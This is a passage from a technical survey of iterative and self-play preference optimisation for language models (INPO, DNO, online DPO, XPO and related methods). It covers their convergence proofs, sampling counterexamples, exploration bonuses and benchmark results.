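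Each response in a pair serves as a sample opponent for the other, so the source of the pairs determines the opponent policy. If the three pairs in the example appeared equally often, the same loss would give 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the differences in win rates against a uniform policy. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD requires samples from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, and these are hard to draw exactly. INPO samples only from the current policy, so ordinary text generation is enough.

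When η = 1/β, the π_t term vanishes and the INPO loss becomes the self-play IPO loss that Ye and colleagues used in their experiments. Minimising that loss exactly on pairs from π_t gives the greedy rule, which circles in the a, b, c game at β = 0.1.

### What the theory proves

Zhang and colleagues prove two convergence results for the exact update. The first bounds the duality gap of the uniform mixture of the policies from T rounds. If D is the largest KL divergence between a policy in the class and the reference policy, and the step size is of order √(D/T), then the gap is also of order √(D/T). The proof bounds the regret of mirror descent by order √(TD) and then applies the mixture argument.

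The second result concerns the last policy, which is the one that INPO returns. If the step size in round t is 2/(β(t + 2)), then

KL(π_Nash ‖ π_T) ≤ 32 C² / (β² (T + 1)).

Here C is the larger of 1 and Bβ, where B bounds the absolute value of log(π / π_ref). C also multiplies the first bound. Zhang and colleagues assume that such a B exists, but exact updates guarantee it. Each update multiplies the spread of log(π / π_ref) across responses by 1 − ηβ and adds at most η, so the spread never exceeds 1/β and C can be 1.

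Neither bound contains the exponential factor e^(1/β), though the second can still be very large. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used β = 1/600 and three rounds. At that β, the second bound falls below 1 only after more than 11 million rounds. It is an upper bound, so convergence may be much faster, but it guarantees nothing about a three-round run.

A more serious limitation is that both theorems require P(y ≻ π_t) for every response y, including responses the policy almost never produces, but INPO has labels only for sampled pairs. The two losses are equivalent when averaged over infinitely many pairs, in which every response eventually appears. A finite sample provides no information about responses missing from it, so very different policies can have the same loss on the data.

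Suppose one response beats all others every time, the others tie with one another, and the KL penalty is negligible. The reference policy gives the good response a probability of one in a million. The exact update with η = 1 multiplies its odds by e^(1/2) in every round, so its probability reaches one half after about 28 rounds. INPO works from samples, so its labels contain no evidence of the good response until it is drawn, which takes about 500,000 pairs on average at the initial probability.

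The proof assumes known win rates, so it doesn't need to count those missing rounds. A regret bound for INPO in practice would have to add the errors from finite data to the regret of the exact updates, and show that these errors stay small even against opponents that play unsampled responses. Zhang and colleagues leave the finite-sample analysis to future work. Nan and colleagues later prove that INPO cannot, in general, achieve a sublinear regret bound without a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

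### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B and trained it for three rounds, each with new prompts. For each prompt, the current policy generated eight responses, and a tournament selected the best and the worst as the training pair. The tournament took eleven comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 28. Either a Bradley–Terry reward model or an explicit preference model made the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. The evaluation also included MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10.

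| Method and labeller | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO, reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO, preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO, preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO, reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO, preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

These were strong results for an 8-billion-parameter model at the time. On AlpacaEval 2, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.4% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.0%. Starting instead from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained on preferences, INPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.8% to 41.8%, compared with 39.2% for SPPO and 35.4% for iterative DPO. The gains did not weaken the models' other abilities. The average score across six academic tests rose from 55.5 to 60.0 for the first model and stayed at about 58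 for the second.

The table is weaker evidence that the game formulation helps. INPO beat iterative DPO by nine points on AlpacaEval 2 even with the reward model as labeller, and a reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Most of INPO's advantage over DPO must therefore come from something else, such as the square loss, the pull towards the previous policy or the choice of hyperparameters. Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO, and Nan and colleagues later found that its scores depend heavily on this setting. Removing the pull towards the reference policy lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.0 point with the preference model and 2.2 with the reward model. The tables omit variation between training runs, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

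The experiments also depart from the theory in two ways. First, the equivalence proof assumes two independent draws from π_t, but the tournament selects the best and worst of eight responses, so the fitted update is no longer the mirror descent step against π_t. Second, the step size η was 200, which sets the target η/2 at 100. Meeting that target exactly would multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 10^43. A brief fine-tuning run almost certainly stops well short of that, in which case the actual step depends as much on the length of training and the optimiser's learning rate as on η.

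### The self-play family

INPO belongs to a group of methods in which the policy plays against itself or a closely related policy. These methods differ mainly in the choice of opponent and in how they obtain win rates.

| Method | What each round computes | Convergence result |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Square loss on labelled pairs from the current policy | With exact updates, mixture gap of order 1/√T; KL from the Nash policy to the last policy of order 1/T |
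| Nash-MD | Mirror descent step against a mixture of the current and reference policies | KL to the last policy of order 1/T |
| SPO | Reinforcement learning, with the win rate against the current policy as reward | Mixture approaches the Nash policy of the game without a KL penalty |
| SPPO | Update from the estimated win rate of each sampled response | Analysis of the game without a KL penalty, with known win rates |
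| Direct Nash Optimization | Fit of log-ratios to differences in win rates | As for SPO, plus an error bound for one round with finite data |
| Optimistic mirror descent, EGPO | Mirror descent with a corrective gradient | General results for this type of method show convergence of the last policy |
| Nash mirror prox | Mirror descent with a trial step before the real one | Last policy converges at a geometric rate |

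Nash-MD is the method closest to INPO. Munos and colleagues show that ordinary mirror descent and Nash-MD use the same KL penalty and differ only in the opponent. Nash-MD's opponent is a mixture of the current and reference policies. In their summarisation experiment, with PaLM 2 as the judge, a version of Nash-MD with 12.5% weight on the reference policy beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and a policy trained only against the reference in 84%. They present the experiment as an illustration and did not tune each method separately.

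Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, come closest to a finite-data analysis. Their method (DNO) computes the win rate of each response against the current policy and fits the log-ratios to the differences in win rate. They bound the squared distance between the fitted policy and the exact update by a coverage coefficient times a quantity that shrinks like 1/N with N samples. The coefficient is the squared error in the log-ratios on pairs drawn from the exact update and the fitted policy, divided by the squared error on the training pairs. It is large if the errors lie on responses missing from the training data. Rosset and colleagues expect these errors to add to the convergence bound for exact updates. The guarantee would then depend on a coefficient that sampling from the current policy may not keep small.

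Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update beats the policy before it, and they offer this as a practical reason to trust the method. The result is less reassuring when preferences are cyclic. In the three-group population described earlier, a learner can follow the cycle, beating its previous policy in every round, and still return to where it began.

The last rows of the table concern speed. An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses it to take the real step from the original point. Mirror prox is the mirror descent version, and EGPO applies the same idea to preference optimisation. Optimistic methods avoid the second measurement by reusing the gradient from the previous round, and *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies this to language models. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference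 Alignment* credits the geometric rate for Nash mirror prox to Tiapkin and colleagues. Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO, 2026) instead extends self-play to several opponents at once, which may be past policies or other models.

For a known game, a geometric rate is far better than 1/√T. Near the equilibrium of the a, b, c game at β = 0.1, even plain mirror descent with η = 1 shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 9% per round, so 48 rounds reduce it by a factor of 100. But these rates are per policy update and assume that every win rate is available without labelling. With the full table of win rates, the only remaining problem is computation. A learner with only a labeller has to choose which comparisons to have labelled, and a faster update rule does not help if the learner never chooses the comparison that would expose a weakness.

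Nan and colleagues classify the analyses of INPO, SPPO, EGPO and Nash mirror prox as results that assume the game is known. They list only three earlier works on learning the game from labels: one by Ye and colleagues, one by Lee and colleagues, and the greedy sampling analysis. All three first fit a preference function, a step INPO was designed to avoid.

### Iterative direct methods in use

Nan and colleagues write that iterative Nash methods have dominated empirical practice. Most of the published evidence for the methods in this section comes from research runs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which cannot establish how developers train the models they release.

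In these runs, the practical algorithm is often close to iterative DPO. Exact DNO needs expected win rates, so Rosset and colleagues ran a simplified version in which GPT-4 Turbo scores several responses from the current policy and one that GPT-4 Turbo generated. This version trains only on pairs with a large difference in score, using the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.

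Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt this version in experiments from 2024. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3% against GPT-4o, and Mistral 7B Instruct from 6.8% to 18.4%. Replacing GPT-4o as the labeller with a larger open model from the same family preserved 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical procedure does not inherit the guarantees of exact DNO.

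Their ablations suggest that much of the benefit comes from the data. Removing the stronger model's responses, or the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, while varying the number of responses sampled per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1. Neither of these data sources has anything to do with finding an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once and used GPT-4o as both labeller and judge in the main runs. They cite evidence that judges favour models trained on the judge's own data, and that a fixed response written to exploit the judge can score 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without answering any question.

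## Why sampling from the current policy can fail

Online DPO and INPO both draw their training pairs from the current policy, which starts as the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never produces a good response, the labeller may not see one for a very long time. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can stall online DPO even when a reward exists. Nan and colleagues prove a similar result for INPO in the a, b, c game. In both examples, nearly every early pair contains the same response twice, and such a pair gives every policy the same loss.

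### Online DPO with a reward

Xie and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward 1/2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller prefers the good response 62% of the time. The reference policy produces the good response with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)), where β is below about 0.087. At β = 0.02, it does so once in 518 responses. The learner can choose only the reference policy or the optimal policy for the regularised reward, which at this β gives the good response virtually every time.

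In each round, online DPO samples a pair of responses from the current policy, has the pair labelled, and minimises the DPO loss on all the labels so far. When the current policy is the reference policy, both responses are ordinary with probability (1 − ε)². If both are ordinary, the preferred and rejected responses are identical, so their log-ratios cancel and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 under either policy. Xie and colleagues break this tie in favour of the reference policy, so the next pair comes from the same distribution and the policy doesn't change until a good response is sampled. The chance that none appears in the first 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%.

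Always giving the good response would raise the expected reward by almost 1/2, with a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8. The reference policy therefore falls short of the optimum by almost 3/8 when ε is small. The theorem's bound is only 1/8 because the proof allows ε to be as large as 1/2. The KL penalty is the same at every β because the good response in the example is rarer when β is smaller.

The theorem covers runs of up to ½ e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02, about 134,000 at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

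The only difficulty is finding the good response. As soon as that response wins one comparison against the ordinary response, the optimal policy has a loss of 0.47 on that label and the reference policy has a loss of 0.69, so the learner switches to the optimal policy and stays with it. If the good response loses its first comparison, which happens 38% of the time, the learner keeps the reference policy and has to wait to sample the good response again.

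Xie and colleagues note that the same argument applies to offline DPO and to iterative DPO, which draws a large batch from each policy instead of a single pair. Online DPO fails here even though it has samples from the current policy. Researchers often attribute offline DPO's weakness to the lack of such samples. Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss.

### INPO in the a, b, c game

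Nan and colleagues' guarantee for ENPO, which adds an explorer to the iterative Nash method, assumes that the policy class contains the mirror descent update of every policy that is not already close to the Nash policy. A counterexample to INPO is informative only if it satisfies the same assumption, which a class of two policies would not do. The class in their counterexample contains the reference policy, a sequence of exact mirror descent updates starting from it (about 36,000 at β = 0.02), and the Nash policy. The correct next policy is therefore always available to the learner, and INPO fails only because its data do not identify that policy.

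As before, a always beats b, b always beats c, and a ties with c. The reference policy answers a and c with probability ε = e^(−1/(4β)) each and b otherwise, where β is at most about 0.09.

As long as the training data contain only b, every pair is (b, b). INPO fits a quantity h that is a difference between two responses, so h(b, b) = 0 and the loss is η²/4 for every policy. The reference policy is therefore a valid minimiser, and Nan and colleagues again let the learner keep it.

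A round with n pairs draws 2n responses, each of which is a or c with probability 2ε. The chance of seeing anything other than b in that round is therefore at most 4nε. Adding this up over T + 1 rounds gives the theorem: if

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4β)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO is still at the reference policy in every round up to T, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

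At β = 0.02, ε is about 3.7 in a million and e^(1/(4β)) is about 268,000. With δ = 10%, the theorem covers any run with up to 6,700 labelled pairs. On average, the learner needs about 134,000 responses, or 67,000 pairs, before a or c appears. Nan and colleagues say in their text that the requirement is of order e^(1/β), which would be 5 × 10^21 here, but their proof gives only e^(1/(4β)). Both are exponential in 1/β, but a large laboratory could meet the smaller requirement at this β.

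A policy that always answers a beats the reference policy in almost every comparison, and its KL penalty is β log(1/ε) = 1/4. Its payoff is therefore about 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, which is 0.25 above an even score of 0.5. A learner that stays at the reference policy has a duality gap of about twice that difference, or 0.5. The penalty is 1/4 at every β, so the gap stays near 0.5 however small β becomes.

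Nan and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the gap, 2β KL(π_ref ‖ π_Nash). The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, which is enough for linear regret, but it shrinks as β falls.

| β | Probability of a under the reference policy | Responses expected before a or c appears | Gap of the reference policy | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67% | 74 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 3.7 in a million | 134,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
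| 0.01 | 1.4 in 100 billion | 36 billion | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The bound is loose because it uses the Nash policy as the opponent. At β = 0.02, the Nash policy answers a about 79% of the time, b 3% and c 18%. Answering c nearly always loses to the reference policy, which nearly always answers b, because b beats c every time. The Nash policy therefore gains only 0.07 against the reference policy, while the policy that always answers a gains 0.25.

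The theorem measures the gap against opponents in the policy class, which does not include the policy that always gives answer a. But when the step size is small, some mirror descent updates in the class give answer a about 99.9% of the time, so the gap within the class is also about 0.5 at β = 0.02. The example is therefore more damaging to INPO than the stated bound suggests.

Sampling *a* once is not enough to make it as likely as *b* either. With η = 1 and β = 0.02, that takes about 35 mirror descent steps, though most of the waiting comes at the start because each step makes *a* easier to sample.

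### How far the examples reach

Both theorems show that for each β some reference policy makes the learner fail, but not that lowering β makes learning harder from a given reference policy. If the reference policy gives the good response a probability of 1%, that response first appears after 100 samples on average, whatever the value of β.

β changes the standard of comparison. In the a, b, c game with a reference policy that almost always answers b, switching to a raises the win rate by about 1/2 and incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), where p is the probability of a under the reference policy. The switch is worthwhile if p is above e^(−1/(2β)), which is 0.7% at β = 0.1 but one in 72 billion at β = 0.02. With a smaller β, the best policy may rely on much rarer responses, and the learner is compared against that policy even though it samples no better than before.

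Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the result for online DPO in a way that keeps these two effects apart. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. Roughly, C is the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy before a good one turns up by chance. In the worst case, online DPO needs a number of labels of at least the order of

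min( C, e^(R_max/β) ),

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The exponential term matters only if coverage is very poor. With a reference policy that gives every response at least 1% of its optimal probability, C is at most 100 and the bound is harmless even at tiny β.

The argument also assumes that the learner stays at the reference policy when every policy has the same loss. The optimal policy minimises the loss equally well, and a learner that happened to pick it would succeed without any data. Staying at the reference policy is more realistic, since gradient descent does not move on a flat loss. But the loss is rarely exactly flat for a real language model. Two sampled answers nearly always differ in wording, so the labels do change the weights, which may make an unseen response more or less likely.

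Good responses usually share features with ordinary ones. Suppose an excellent answer needs five independent features, each of which appears in 8% of samples. All five appear together about 3.3 times in a million, close to ε in the game at β = 0.02. If each feature improves the win rate by itself, the learner can sample every feature in a small batch, raise their probabilities separately, and soon produce the full combination. If the labeller rewards only the full combination, as it might with a correct proof, the learner has no intermediate steps to learn from, and the counterexample is a fair model of the problem.

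### Whether real models hide good responses this deeply

Nan and colleagues' training runs show that at least one real reference policy is very different from the one in their example. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO at β = 0.0025, where e^(−1/(4β)) is about 4 × 10^(−44). If the better responses had been that rare, INPO would never have sampled one. But three rounds without an explorer raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 28.6% to 45.8%, so the starting model must have been producing many responses better than its average. This doesn't show that INPO found the best responses available, because a policy can improve a great deal while still missing rare ones.

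At the smallest β that Nan and colleagues tried, 0.000625, INPO finished at 26.8% and fell below the starting model on all four of their measures in every run. They attribute this result to the step size, which they also made eight times larger in that configuration. It is probably not the failure that the counterexample predicts at small β, because in that failure the policy stays at the reference policy, and here it got worse.

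Xie and colleagues ran their experiments with β = 0.1, which is just outside the theorem's range, so the results cannot test their bound. Even if the theorem allowed that value, the formula would cover fewer than two rounds.

Sampling is more likely to find a rare good behaviour if it applies to many prompts. Each round of INPO sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, or 160,000 in total. In the game at β = 0.02, that many draws would contain a or c about once on average. A learner could therefore discover an equally rare habit that helps on every prompt, such as a better way to organise an answer, within a round or so. If an insight is specific to one prompt, the eight draws for that prompt would have only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including a response as rare as a.

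In ablations by Tsai and colleagues, models did worse without the stronger model's responses, but drawing up to seven samples per prompt from the policy itself hardly helped. This could be because the useful responses were too rare for seven draws to find, or because the stronger model's answers helped for some reason unrelated to rarity.

Large probability ratios do not prove that responses are hidden either. In the run cited by Ye and colleagues, the average ratio passed e^25 (the value of 1/ε in the game at β = 0.01), but the policy still reached its final responses, presumably through many intermediate ones.

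In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the most developed theoretical case for passive sampling. They object that the two-response example covers only the time before the learner finds the good response, not how fast it learns afterwards, which is when DPO is useful in practice. They analyse a version of online DPO that draws a fresh batch from the current policy each round, without an exploration bonus. If the batch is larger than a coverage threshold, each update moves the policy closer to the optimum. The new policy samples the important responses more often, so the next batch is more informative and the next error smaller.

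As a result, the error shrinks geometrically from round to round. Reaching a target error e takes on the order of C′ log(1/e) labels in total, where C′ is the threshold. A learner that samples only from the reference policy needs on the order of C′/e² labels in the worst case. Ignoring constants, with a threshold of 1,000 and a target error of 0.01, that is about 4,600 labels compared with 10 million. Kim and colleagues report that in their experiments on alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

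This result is compatible with the counterexamples because the learner still has to reach the threshold. In the worst case, C′ is exponential in the distance between the parameters of the reference and optimal policies, and for a fixed reward that distance grows like 1/β. Kim and colleagues point out that C′ may be much smaller in practice, possibly polynomial in that distance. They also propose removing the dependence on coverage altogether by adding responses from a sampling design computed before training. Their theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model and policies that are log-linear in known features, so it doesn't provide a comparable remedy for INPO when preferences are cyclic.

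The evidence supports passive sampling where the reference policy already produces reasonably good responses, as seems true of the chat benchmarks in these papers. It has much less bearing on tasks that require a response the model almost never writes. Foster and colleagues give novel proofs as an example, and argue that passive methods are unlikely to find one by chance.

They also show that exploration has limits. Their analysis counts labels and generated responses separately, again for log-linear policies and a scalar reward. With a good exploration method, the number of labels needed does not have to depend on C. But in the worst case, any algorithm that accesses the model by sampling must generate at least on the order of min(C, e^(R_max/β)) responses, even if it can sample from every policy in the class.

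The same paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit by drawing many responses from the reference policy and using them to narrow down what to send to the labeller. The number of labels it needs is polynomial in the number of features, 1/β and the inverse of the target error, and the number of responses it generates is polynomial in C and the number of labels. For the a, b, c game at β = 0.02, sampling 134,000 responses from the reference policy is cheap compared with paying people to label 67,000 pairs, so separating generation from labelling would help a lot. At β = 0.01, the same search would take 36 billion responses, which would be impractical even with the savings on labels.

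## XPO, exploration when a reward exists

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) is a version of online DPO that can find good responses even if the reference policy almost never produces them. It adds one term to the DPO loss and draws one response in each pair from the reference policy. It uses no minimax oracle and no separate reward model. Xie and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of labels XPO needs does not grow exponentially with 1/β. But the proof assumes an exact minimiser of the loss, and the bound still grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

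### The algorithm

The learner starts with π_1 = π_ref and no data. Round t has three steps.

1. Sample. Draw a prompt x_t, one response y_t from the current policy π_t and one response ỹ_t from the reference policy.
2. Label. Ask the labeller which of the two is better, and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Train. Choose π_(t+1) as the policy π that minimises

α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i) − Σ_i log σ( β log(π(y_i⁺ | x_i) / π_ref(y_i⁺ | x_i)) − β log(π(y_i⁻ | x_i) / π_ref(y_i⁻ | x_i)) ).

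Both sums run over all rounds so far. The first, with a positive weight α, penalises the policy for giving high probability to responses from the reference policy. The second is the DPO loss. After T rounds the learner keeps whichever of its policies has the highest KL-regularised reward, which it can estimate on validation data. Each round uses one label, though the guarantee also covers versions with fewer rounds and larger batches.

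The new term lowers the log-likelihood of responses that the starting model tends to give, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of its example responses. Because probabilities add up to one, this moves probability to other responses. The DPO loss limits the shift, because a policy that contradicts the labels has a high loss.

### Why this amounts to optimism

XPO explores optimistically, as the earlier confidence-set methods do, by acting on the most favourable explanation of the data. The learner then either earns a high reward, if that explanation is right, or collects data that disprove it.

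XPO contains no explicit reward to be optimistic about, but every policy implies one. By the DPO derivation, a policy π is optimal for some reward r̂ that satisfies

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r̂(x, y) − V̂(x), with V̂(x) = β log Z(x).

V̂(x) is also the highest regularised reward that any policy could achieve on prompt x if r̂ were the true reward. Averaging both sides over responses from the reference policy and rearranging gives

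V̂(x) − E_ref[r̂(x, y)] = −β E_ref[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

The left side is the possible improvement over the reference policy's average reward if r̂ were the true reward. The right side grows as π gives lower log-probability to reference responses. So when two implied rewards fit the labels equally well, XPO chooses the one with the larger possible improvement.

The two-response example on which online DPO fails shows the effect. At β = 0.02, the first pair almost certainly contains the ordinary response twice, so the DPO loss is the same for the reference and optimal policies. But the ordinary response has a log-probability of about −0.002 under the reference policy and −18.75 under the optimal one, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy. The second round then compares the good response with the ordinary one.

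The good response loses that comparison 38% of the time. When it does, the optimal policy fits the label worse by 0.28, and with α = 0.001 the learner goes back to the reference policy. But each further ordinary response from the reference policy counts 0.019 in favour of the optimal policy, so the learner tries the good response again after about 15 rounds. A large α can keep the learner on responses already shown by the labels to be poor. The theorem therefore makes α proportional to β/√T.

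Drawing ỹ from the reference policy also matters, because if both responses came from the current policy, a policy that always gave one answer would produce only identical pairs. If optimism had shifted the policy to an untested answer, those pairs would provide no evidence of whether the answer was good. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their guarantee still holds if ỹ comes from any other fixed source or from a uniform mixture of all policies so far.

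### What the theorem guarantees

Let π* be the optimal policy for the KL-regularised reward J(π), and π̂ the policy that XPO returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √( C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T ).

Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The policy class Π is finite in this statement, and every policy π in it satisfies |log(π/π_ref)| ≤ V_max/β. The main assumption is realisability, meaning that Π contains π*, or equivalently that some policy in Π encodes the true reward.

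The coverability coefficient C_cov is the largest ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over all policies π in the class and responses y, where μ is a single distribution over responses chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. For one prompt, it equals Σ_y max_π π(y | x). In the two-response example, the reference policy nearly always gives one response and the optimal policy nearly always gives the other, so C_cov is about 2 at every small β. The ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy, which governs passive methods, is about 518 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01. A good covering distribution μ must exist, but the learner does not need to know it.

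For a flexible model, a good covering distribution may not exist. If for every response some policy in the class nearly always gives that response, C_cov equals the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Xie and colleagues point out that C_cov can be much smaller when the policies in the class resemble one another. They also prove a more general version of the theorem using a quantity like the eluder coefficient, which is roughly d when the reward is linear in d known features. Both versions depend on the structure of the policy class rather than on the reference policy, and it is unclear how favourable that structure is for real language models.

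The bound holds at every β, so letting β shrink as T grows gives a guarantee for the reward without a KL penalty. This would be impossible if the bound contained e^(1/β).

The DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies (policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation), but the term XPO adds makes it non-convex. The loss becomes convex again for β above roughly R_max, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as β approaches zero. XPO therefore saves labels in the same range of β where its optimisation oracle is hardest to approximate. The loss is still differentiable, so developers can run gradient descent on it, whereas earlier optimistic methods for general model classes required solving constrained problems that are neither convex nor differentiable.

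### Why no confidence set is needed

The proof starts from an exact formula for the shortfall of any policy π. Write e_π(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) for the difference between the implied reward and the true one, leaving out the prompt. Then

J(π*) − J(π) = β E_ref[log π(y) − log π*(y)] + E_π[e_π(y)] − E_ref[e_π(y)].

The expression r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals J(π*) for every response, so its average over responses from any policy, including π_ref, is also J(π*). Adding and subtracting β E_ref[log π(y)/π_ref(y)] gives the formula.

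The XPO term pushes down the log-probability difference on the right. The remaining part measures how badly π predicts the reward difference between one of its own responses and a reference response, which is the kind of pair XPO sends to the labeller.

However, the labels so far come from earlier policies, so π_t may fit all of them and still be wrong about its own responses. This can happen only if π_t favours responses that earlier policies rarely gave. As in the proof for Optimistic ELHF, such errors cannot continue indefinitely, and here C_cov limits their total over T rounds.

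The proof then compares π_t with π*. Since π* belongs to the class and π_t minimises the loss, π_t can fit the labels worse than π* only if its optimism term in the loss is lower by at least as much. This bounds a weighted sum of the log-probability difference and the squared prediction errors on past pairs, up to sampling error. Choosing α to balance the terms gives the √(C_cov/T) rate.

XPO replaces the hard limit of a confidence set with a tradeoff, where α sets how much fit to the preference data the learner may give up for more optimism. It needs no separate reward model because, as in DPO, the policy encodes the reward, and its log-probabilities on reference responses measure the possible improvement.

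Xie and colleagues make the argument token by token, treating the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. They show that DPO implicitly estimates Q*, the best regularised reward still achievable after each token. The per-response formula holds because appending a token to a text always produces the same new text. If the environment responded at random, as it might when a model uses external tools, the formula would fail for individual responses, and Xie and colleagues believe the DPO loss would then need changes.

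### Experiments

Xie and colleagues added the XPO term to an existing iterative DPO pipeline and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a preference model to label the responses. Their DPO baseline used the same setup with α = 0. They also evaluated the original pipeline's final model, which was trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt instead of two. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics.

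| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Original pipeline, eight responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

After three rounds, XPO leads iterative DPO by about two points on both chat benchmarks and avoids most of DPO's decline in mathematics. But Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on these benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, so the lead may be due to chance. XPO used a quarter as many responses as the original pipeline and did better on Arena-Hard but worse on AlpacaEval 2. These results suggest that the term does no harm in ordinary chat training, but they are weak evidence that it finds responses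 passive sampling would miss.

### SELM and value-incentivised preference optimisation

Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) and value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), published by two other groups in the same week of 2024, use similar bonuses. Both treat a whole response as a single action, without the token-level analysis.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, reduce all three methods to one idea. Each chooses the reward r̂ that maximises

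(log-likelihood of the labels under r̂) + α max_π J(π, r̂),

where J(π, r̂) is the regularised reward of π if r̂ were true. The maximum over policies is V̂, averaged over prompts. Adding a constant to r̂ would raise V̂ without changing the fit to the labels, so we fix the average reward under the reference policy at zero. By the formula above, V̂ then equals −β E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], which gives the XPO term up to a rescaling of α. The methods are therefore closer in their losses than in their derivations.

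The guarantees differ more. When all three papers were new, Xie and colleagues wrote that SELM had no bound on the number of samples, and that the bound for VPO covered only rewards linear in known features and was exponential in the KL parameter. Chen and colleagues later described all three methods as provably sample-efficient, apart from their exponential dependence on the reward range.

Reversing the sign of the bonus turns optimism into pessimism. Xie and colleagues note that another group used the pessimistic version to train on a fixed dataset, where the learner cannot test optimistic guesses and does better by staying near responses that the data cover.

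### The exponential dependence on the reward range

The XPO bound contains e^(2R_max), and because the error falls only as 1/√T, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows as e^(4R_max). This factor is about 55 when R_max is 1, 163,000 when it is 3, and 485 million when it is 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a range of 5 means the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, which is a modest requirement when comparing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with a nonsensical one.

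The factor comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. Suppose a reference response has reward 0 and two better responses have rewards 6 and 7. They beat the reference response 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. Telling them apart by these win rates takes about 5,500 comparisons of each before the difference reaches two standard errors. Compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. The choice of opponent makes the problem hundreds of times harder, and XPO always uses the reference policy as the opponent. (The bound is far more pessimistic than this example, since e^(4R_max) at R_max = 7 is over a trillion.)

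Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and observe that every earlier guarantee for the model contains it. Chen and colleagues show that a learner can avoid the dependence by changing what it compares. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, differs from XPO in two respects.

- The bonus is the policy's estimated probability of beating a fixed opponent, called the sampler, instead of its estimated reward. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so the learner gains little from imagining enormous rewards.
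- Training runs in about R_max stages. The sampler is the reference policy in the first stage, and after each stage the learner replaces it with a uniform mixture of the policies from that stage.

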